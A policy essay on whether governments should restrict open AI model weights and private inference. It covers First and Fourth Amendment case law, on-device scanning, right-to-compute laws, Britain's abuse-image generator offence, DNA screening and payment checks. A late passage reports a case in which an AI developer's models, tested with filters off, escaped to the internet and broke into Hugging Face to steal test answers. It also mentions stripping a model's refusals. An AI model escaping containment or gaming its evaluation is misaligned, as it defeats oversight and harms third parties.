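The American argument about model weights began with encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle that demonstrated a way to encrypt messages. The State Department classed it as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it where foreigners could read it. He sued, and a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be protected speech even though a computer can act on it. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

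The judges also objected that the licensing system let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy. The system set no deadline once a case reached the President, and no court could review the final decision. Lawyers call a rule that requires permission before publication a prior restraint, and American courts rarely accept one without strict safeguards.

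The ruling did not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program that a computer runs. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, adds that the ruling has no legal force, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the court never issued a new ruling in the case.

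A second case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), produced a ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to put the same code on his website. The Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but held that courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them directly and materially. The court sent the case back without applying this test. A ban on model weights might fail that test if offenders could easily get the weights elsewhere.

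Model weights are more like object code than source code, since not even an expert can read billions of numbers and see what a model will do. Rozenshtein concludes that publishing weights is generally not speech. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that nobody can read the surface of a CD or the raw data of a digital image either, yet both can hold protected speech. Developers also select a model's training text, much as an editor selects what goes into an anthology. Paradis would therefore apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

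Paradis is right that speech can take a form people cannot read. But a CD reproduces a song that someone wanted others to hear, whereas a model gives answers that nobody chose in advance. Rozenshtein and two co-authors make a similar point in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, and argue that a narrow safety law would survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights were partly speech. For example, a state can ban outdoor fires during a drought even though the ban also stops protesters from burning effigies.

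The law on whether code is protected speech is still changing. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give unlicensed people the files for 3D-printing a gun. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in February (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code can be speech but found that the company had not provided enough facts to show that its code was expressive. In August, the company asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs this extra evidence (Defense Distributed, 2026). A win for the company would help people who publish model weights, though they would still have to show that weights communicate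 something.

These cases are about publishing, and someone who only runs a model at home has a different claim. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even if the game's object code is not speech. He adds that most people can use a hosted model instead. That is less helpful to someone who self-hosts, because a hosted service would record their questions. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that a state could not punish someone merely for having obscene films at home, but in 1990 it let states punish possession of child abuse images, which harm the children in them. A ban on possessing weights would fall between these cases, since weights can help someone cause harm but are mostly used for ordinary work.

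Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible, because the protections would be a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole system. They could be based on a 1965 Supreme Court decision about film censorship, which the judges in Bernstein's case used as a guide. The Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to block a film, and prove there that the film was unprotected. A licensing agency for weights could likewise be required to publish its tests in advance, decide within 30 days, and persuade a judge before blocking a release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably allow a licensing system with proper procedures, but warn that American agencies may make rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

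### What would watching local inference require?

An authority would need software on every machine to find out what people were asking their own models. The software would have to read prompts and answers, flag any that seemed dangerous, report them over the internet, and prevent the computer's owner from removing it.

In August 2021 Apple announced a similar plan for photographs. iPhones would compute a fingerprint of each picture before uploading it to iCloud, and compare it with fingerprints of known child abuse images. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would examine the pictures and report the account. Apple estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprint software from the phones and made a harmless picture with the same fingerprint as another. Critics also warned that governments could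 order Apple to add political images to the list. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 its director of user privacy wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

Apple's task was much easier than scanning local models would be. It had a list of known images to look for, whereas a dangerous prompt may never have been written before. Apple also controlled the phone's hardware and operating system, and customers could avoid the scan by not using iCloud Photos. A scanner for local models would have to search material that never leaves the computer, and many self-hosters could remove it by installing a different operating system.

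False alarms would also be a serious problem. Suppose ten million people each send 20 prompts a day to local models. A scanner that wrongly flags only one harmless prompt in a million would produce about 200 false alarms a day. If one prompt in 100 million sought serious help with a weapon, the scanner could find at most two real cases a day, so about 99% of its reports would concern innocent people.

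In the United States, compulsory scanning would probably conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to search a home, which requires evidence about that particular place. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that officers had searched a house by pointing a thermal camera at it from the street to detect lamps for growing cannabis. American police therefore could not routinely scan homes for the heat of AI chips. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city utility was searching homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, but allowed the practice because the utility was managing the grid rather than looking for crimes.

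The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not prevent a company from choosing to scan its customers' files. But if a law forced companies to scan, courts would probably treat them as government agents. Officials might defend the scanner by comparing it to a drug-sniffing dog. The Supreme Court has let police walk a dog around a stopped car, partly because the dog reveals only illegal drugs. But in 2013 it held that bringing a dog to a front door to sniff for drugs was a search. A scanner that wrongly reports a private conversation also reveals much more than a dog that wrongly alerts to a car.

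Identity checks on cloud customers have a much firmer legal basis. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect customers' ordinary bank records. In 2018 it required a warrant for records of a phone's past locations, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A cloud customer's name and bill resemble bank records, but a detailed log of the customer's work would be more like the location records.

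European courts reach similar results by asking whether a measure is proportionate: whether it serves a legitimate aim, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of almost everyone's communications for at least six months, partly because it covered people with no connection to crime. In 2024 the court let France keep records linking internet addresses to names, provided that officials could not use them to build a detailed picture of someone's life. The same year, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia could not make the messaging service Telegram weaken encryption for all its users in order to read a few suspects' messages. Keeping records of who rented a server could probably pass these tests, but scanning everyone's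 prompts probably could not.

### Who might abuse the controls?

Governments could use a system that blocks dangerous models to block politically unwelcome ones too. Paradis reports that Chinese regulators already examine models' training data and answers, and that developers compile sensitive keywords such as "Winnie the Pooh", a mocking nickname for President Xi Jinping. Someone in China with a graphics card can still run an uncensored model in private. If chips ran only approved models, the Chinese government could demand to choose the approved models for every chip sold in the country.

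Democratic governments can abuse such powers too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June 2026 order against Anthropic was an attempt to block Fable for everyone, Americans included, and in effect created a licensing system. Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. EFF linked the order to an earlier dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or spying on Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that a federal court in California had found one version of that declaration to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court had upheld another. Whatever its motive, the June order did not affect people running open models on their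 own machines, though an order to revoke a model's approval on every chip could have affected them.

Large companies might also use an approval system to keep out competitors, for example by lobbying for tests that only they could afford. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that restricting open weights would push start-ups towards a few closed services, whose owners would set the prices. The organisation campaigns for open software, but its reasoning is sound, since a business that can run its own model has an alternative if a provider raises prices. The market is already becoming more concentrated. Nvidia, which dominates AI chips, has acquired Hugging Face, according to Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*.

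Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, who wrote that essay, is mainly concerned with dissidents. When an activist plans a protest with a hosted model, the provider has a record that a government can request or a spy can steal. Running the model locally avoids creating that record. Gladstein reports that activists the foundation trained have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

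Gladstein overstates the case by calling open weights the only way for dissidents to use AI without leaking information to a regime. Police can seize a laptop or infect it with spyware, and a hosted service using confidential computing could keep its staff from reading prompts. Gladstein also admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI agents that activists need. But a dissident who uses a local model has to trust fewer people. A secret police force can run open weights too, but it can usually also buy hosted services or train its own models, so restrictions would probably hurt the dissident more.

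### Who would lose most from restrictions?

People and countries without their own computing infrastructure depend most on free model weights. Gomes cites a finding that the United States and China together have 49 cloud regions (groups of data centres) with AI chips, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. The United States alone has about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters. A country that cannot train a model can still download one, adapt it to a local language and run it on a modest server. This remains an advantage as hosted AI gets cheaper, because customers of hosted services still have to send their data abroad and accept the provider's terms.

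Individuals face similar obstacles. Gladstein points out that hosted services usually require a card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. Strict identity checks would also exclude many people without official documents. Controls on new chips could raise the price of old ones, which would matter most to people who can only afford second-hand chips.

But people in poorer countries are also victims of AI-assisted fraud and hacking, and many have weaker defences against it, so they have an interest in some restrictions as well as in access. Gomes considers a compromise that pairs restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, but prefers to leave weights open and build safeguards into chips. Subsidised access would help a hospital or a university much more than a dissident, who may have good reason to avoid any service that a government supervises.

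### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have considered laws that would limit their own power to regulate computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first to pass. Under the act, a state or local restriction on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. This test is close to the strict scrutiny that Paradis wants for language models, but it covers hardware and software whether or not they count as speech. ALEC, a group that writes model bills for American state legislators, supports such laws because they make the government justify a restriction instead of making citizens prove it unjustified.

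The act gives four examples of compelling interests:

- requiring a risk policy where AI controls critical infrastructure,
- acting against fraud and deception,
- protecting people from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes, and
- preventing nuisances such as noise from data centres.

The list is not exhaustive, so a court could also accept preventing a biological attack. The act leaves intellectual-property law and all federal law unchanged, so although it could stop a Montana city from banning AI servers in homes, it could not stop Congress from requiring an allow-list in every graphics card. The act protects only lawful purposes, so the state can still punish people who use a private model to commit crimes.

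Montana still seems to be the only state with a full right-to-compute law. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes a narrower Arizona law from 2025, which stops local governments from restricting a person's use of computing power at home. New Hampshire's bill closely followed Montana's but did not become law. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* says it was sent for further study after a Senate vote in May. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that Ohio and South Dakota were considering similar bills and that Idaho's had failed in committee.

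Gizmodo also noted that these laws were appearing as large companies were racing to build data centres. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* supports such laws and openly argues that they would help states compete for data-centre projects and jobs. Montana's test treats a gaming computer and a building full of AI chips the same, although the case for leaving people alone is much stronger for the gaming computer.

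### Does the danger justify the intrusion?

Supporters of controls reply that societies already license many dangerous things. Mark and Scher point to American regulators that certify aircraft designs, test medicines in stages, and require separate permits to build and to operate a nuclear reactor. These rules mostly burden a small number of companies, so they are good models for regulating AI developers but not people at home.

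Restrictions on explosive ingredients are a closer comparison. EU law restricts public sales of concentrated hydrogen peroxide, which people can use to make bombs, but allows weaker solutions such as hair bleach. The nearest equivalent to concentration in computing is the number and type of chips. A limit on large clusters is easier to defend than one on gaming cards, because any card strong enough for new games can also run a harmful model.

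Severe risks can justify some limits on everyone, such as airport security. But passengers go through security only when they fly, whereas a scanner on a personal computer would run all the time and in the home. The main proposals differ greatly in how intrusive they are and how many people they affect.

| Measure | What an authority could learn or control | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity checks | A customer's name and bill, but not their prompts | Everyone who rents a powerful server |
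| Register of large clusters | Who owns the chips and where they are | Mostly companies and universities |
| Register of gaming cards | Owners' names and addresses | Millions of people, most of them gamers |
| On-device scanning | Prompts, answers and perhaps other files | Everyone with a covered computer |
| Chip allow-list | Which models and other software can run | Buyers of new cards, and eventually almost every owner |

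Rules for data centres are the easiest to justify. At the prices Rahman used, 16 H100s in servers cost about $800,000, so a register that starts at 16 chips would include very few private individuals. Cloud identity checks affect more people, but each person loses little privacy if investigators need a court order to see the records. A register of gaming cards is harder to defend, because it would reveal almost nothing about what the owners were doing.

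On-device scanning would be the worst measure for privacy. An allow-list need not report anything to anyone, but it would restrict people's freedom more, because they would need permission to run each new program, which scanning doesn't require. An allow-list would also be the easiest measure to turn against dissidents and competitors.

To justify an allow-list, a government would need strong evidence that a model small enough for a gaming card could give a novice decisive help with a weapon. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind for the hosted models of mid-2025. If a trial of newer models found such an effect, the government would still have to show, as in Junger's case, that its rule would reduce the danger. That would be difficult while millions of older cards could run the same model without approval.

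## What can be done about misuse without controlling computers or weights?

Fraud is the same crime whether the offender ran the AI model on a hosted service, a rented server or a gaming card at home. Governments therefore don't need to inspect anyone's computer to punish what people do with AI, or to strengthen the defenses of the banks, DNA suppliers and software that an offender must get past. In a July 2026 essay for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer and partner in a firm that invests in AI companies, argued that regulators and prosecutors should "focus on conduct, not code". The essay's examples, such as credential fraud and theft of trade secrets, mostly concern businesses that investigators can find. Private misuse is harder to prosecute because someone has to notice it first.

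### How offenders with private models get caught

In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a child what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. According to the Seventh Circuit's appeals ruling in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that he installed the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it draw genitals, and made hundreds of images. Nothing about the laptop had alerted anyone, and police found him because of the messages, in which he had allegedly also explained how he made the images.

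Prosecutors accept that the images show no real child. In August 2026 the court therefore held that prosecutors could not charge Anderegg merely with possessing them at home. It followed Supreme Court decisions from 1969 and 2002, although the judges had some concerns about applying those decisions to modern image models. He still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a child.

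British law has no such protection for private possession (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*). But British police also often depend on offenders contacting other people. Hugh Nelson, who used software with AI features to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, was exposed when he offered his services to an undercover officer. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for this and other offences.

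Such prosecutions have not stopped the images from spreading. The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. The charity found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its figures depend partly on where its analysts look, and they leave out images that offenders never share.

Hackers can also do a lot of damage before a court stops them. Uren reports that in July 2026 two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider each received five and a half years in prison for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. American prosecutors link the group to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransoms. Many members were teenagers, who one specialist says are hard to deter and, in the United States, hard to arrest before they turn 18. Self-hosting would make such investigations harder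 because no AI provider would have a record of the prompts, but police could still follow the ransom money and question accomplices.

The threat of prison deters people only if they expect to be caught. A crude measure of the threat is

expected sentence = chance of conviction × length of sentence.

If a crime carries five years in prison and 1% of offenders are convicted, the expected sentence is about 18 days. Research generally finds that raising the chance of capture deters crime more than lengthening sentences does. Someone who uses a model alone and sends nothing to anyone is very unlikely to be caught.

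### Britain's offence on abuse-image generators

Making or possessing AI-generated abuse images was already a crime in Britain, but possessing a model built to make them was not. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence for England and Wales, and neighbouring sections do the same for Scotland and Northern Ireland. A person commits the offence by

- making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or
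- possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing.

A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The offence can therefore cover a complete model, a website that runs one, or a small file of extra weights that someone adds to an ordinary image model. The maximum sentence is five years.

Someone who possesses or supplies a generator has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. People who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time also have a defence. The act also protects the intelligence agencies, the media regulator Ofcom, and people preventing or investigating crime. A model hub is not guilty if it did not know that a user had uploaded a generator and promptly removes the file once it finds out.

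According to its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government wanted the new offence because offenders were training ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation had found a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. Under the new law, police could arrest a seller without finding any images the seller had made. A related provision extends an existing ban on manuals for child abusers to guides for making AI abuse images.

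The act became law on April 29, 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of its provisions took effect on June 29. In August, the version of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on the government's legislation website still listed the image-generator offence as not in force. Nobody could have been prosecuted under it by then, so it is too early to judge the offence's effect.

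The act may also help border officers enforce the existing ban on images. If they reasonably suspect that a traveller's device holds abuse images, the act lets them require the traveller to unlock it for a scan of about 15 seconds. In trials, 70% of 44 devices examined with their owners' consent produced useful intelligence. But the scan detects only images already in a police database, so it would miss models and newly generated images.

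### Why this rule would not suit a general model

Hardly anyone except investigators and authorised testers has an innocent reason to own a model trained on abuse images. Possession is therefore good evidence of bad intent, and a ban deprives other people of little. A ban on possessing Kimi K3.1 Pro would be very different. If one user in 10,000 wanted help with a serious crime, it would criminalise 9,999 users who didn't for each one who did.

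The government says its offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But the act does not use the word "optimised", and courts will have to decide what counts as adapting a model for abuse images. An add-on that lets Stable Diffusion draw genitals, like the one Anderegg allegedly used, is a difficult case because many people use such add-ons to make legal pornography of adults. An add-on trained on abuse images is a much clearer case.

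Britain has taken a somewhat different approach to tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), police guidance published in October, covers people who make or supply the tools. Concentrating on suppliers gives police fewer people to find and less reason to search private computers, but existing users keep their copies.

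For general tools, a law can make the owner's purpose part of the crime. Since 2007 it has been an offence in England to possess any article, including a computer program, for use in fraud. Prosecutors must show that the owner intended someone to use it that way. A copy of Kimi could qualify if police found it alongside a list of victims and a set of fake bank messages, while the same file on an accountant's computer would be legal. Requiring proof of intent protects innocent owners well, but it means police need evidence beyond the file itself before they can make an arrest.

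Laws against preparing biological weapons work in much the same way. In the United States, someone who tries to develop such a weapon can face life in prison even if the attempt fails. Saved answers from a self-hosted model could help prove what the person was planning, if something else had led investigators to the computer.

### Who can be sued?

Civil liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, gives businesses a financial reason to prevent it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer.

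Suppose a company removes the safeguards from an open model and uses it to build a health app, which then advises a customer to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The customer could sue the company even though another developer trained the model, and running the model on its own server would not give the company a defense. The company would therefore have good reason to test its changes and keep records, and its insurer might require both.

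The directive would do little for most victims of deliberate misuse. It covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but someone who loses only money to a fraudster cannot claim under it. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts an altered model without charge would normally not be liable. Victims could still sue the fraudster or the hobbyist under ordinary national law, but they would need to identify that person and prove fault.

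Gomes acknowledges that liability, though it creates incentives for commercial actors, does not address non-commercial misuse. An anonymous user has no reputation or insurer and may have no money to pay damages. Making hubs or developers liable instead would give victims someone to sue, but developers might then stop publishing useful models to avoid paying for crimes they could not prevent.

### Screening DNA orders

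A model can give instructions for making a virus but cannot supply the materials. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs to order pieces of DNA from a company. Many companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to do both, has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

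Membership does not guarantee that screening works. In a 2023 test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the fragments. The researchers had the backing of a plausible biosecurity organisation, which a criminal might lack, but the result still suggests that a determined buyer could evade screening.

AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The result is encouraging because a few companies could improve this defence without changing anyone's computer.

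Screening DNA orders remains voluntary in much of the world, which is its main weakness. An American policy required screening for DNA bought with federal research money, but in May 2025 the White House ordered a replacement within 90 days and then missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. A law that covered every supplier would affect far fewer people than a lock on graphics cards, but it would also have to cover machines that let laboratories print their own DNA.

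Screening DNA orders cannot stop every biological weapon. Ricin, for example, comes from castor beans, and making it requires no synthetic DNA. In 2018 German police arrested a man who had produced ricin in his flat in Cologne, after a foreign intelligence service noticed that he had bought a large number of the beans online.

### Checks on payments

A fraudster who has persuaded a victim still needs the victim to pay, and banks can intervene at that point. British banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. British banks can also hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a transfer, so they have a financial reason to use these powers.

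The results are mixed. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, recorded 20% fewer cases of this kind of fraud in 2024 than in 2023, but losses fell by only 2%. In the first half of 2025, cases fell again, but losses were 12% higher than a year earlier. Banks may be stopping many small frauds while criminals concentrate on larger ones. The figures don't separate the effect of the checks from other changes, or record how many of the fraudsters used AI.

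Criminals can get around identity checks by paying to use someone else's genuine account or by asking for cryptocurrency. Even so, payment checks work equally well whether a message comes from a hosted model, a private one or a human. They do not help victims of harassment, because a harasser does not need to receive money.

### Repairing software faster

More secure software can prevent an attack regardless of which model the attacker uses. Uren reports that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July 2026. Researchers had probably found many of them with AI. The count overstates the danger, because the project assigns vulnerability numbers to many bugs that attackers may never exploit, but AI does seem to be helping defenders find flaws on a large scale.

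Finding a flaw protects people only once they install the fix. The security company Mandiant studied flaws that were first exploited in 2023 after a fix was available, and found that attackers took five days on average to exploit them. Verizon reported in 2025 that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of a group of exploited flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks, and had taken a median of 32 days. The two studies cover different flaws, but the gap is large. The Firefox experiment described earlier showed that AI can make this gap more dangerous by turning a published fix into a working attack.

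Automatic updates would narrow the gap most for home users. Hospitals and factories often have to test an update before installing it, and some old devices no longer receive any. Governments could require manufacturers to support products for longer, which would also protect people against attackers who don't use AI.

### A defender with its own model

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a self-hosted model helping a victim. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then stole credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the activity, and its staff had to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 logged events.

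According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the hosted models whose safeguards blocked this work were Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM 5.2 on the company's own hardware, and it helped them reconstruct the timeline, find the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that the intruder was a group of its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off. The models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. In this incident, therefore, only the defenders needed open weights.

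An attacker could also run GLM 5.2 after training away its refusals. In July the model probably helped defenders more, since reading a log is easier than carrying out a long attack, and GLM 5.2 had stalled partway through the British government's network test. That advantage may not last, since Uren expected open models to be capable of a similar attack before long, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done much better in such tests.

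Companies that offer hosted models can reduce defenders' need for open models by giving vetted security teams versions with fewer restrictions, and can withdraw this access if someone abuses it. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. But a victim needs approval before an attack starts and must be willing to send its evidence to another company, which in Hugging Face's case might have been the one whose models had broken in.

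One company's account is not enough to show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face did not compare GLM 5.2 with an unrestricted hosted model, and many smaller victims would lack the hardware or staff to run GLM 5.2 themselves.

### What each measure can prevent

These measures prevent harm best when the offender needs a bank, a supplier or a vulnerable computer as well as the model. If the model alone is enough, the law can usually act only after somebody discovers the harm.

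| Harm | What could prevent it | What the law can do afterwards | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images made at home | Arresting people who sell specialised models | Punish makers and sharers, and in Britain anyone who possesses the images | Images that nobody else sees |
| Personalised fraud | Payment checks and delays | Punish the fraudster and, in some countries, make banks repay victims | Cryptocurrency payments and offenders abroad |
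| Harassment | Closing the harasser's accounts | Prosecute, or order the person to stop | Harassers who stay anonymous |
| Hacking | Prompt repairs | Punish hackers whom police can identify and arrest | Unrepaired systems and hackers protected by a state |
| Biological attack | DNA screening and arrests during preparation | Punish surviving attackers | Suppliers that do not screen, and weapons that need no synthetic DNA |
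| Bad advice from a company's modified model | Testing, encouraged by the risk of a lawsuit | Compensate injured customers | Models that hobbyists give away |

Punishment is a reasonable response to most fraud, because a court can order repayment and a prison sentence stops the offender for a while, but it is a very poor response to an epidemic. Compulsory DNA screening should therefore take priority over new penalties for possessing general models, even though a careful attacker might still evade it.
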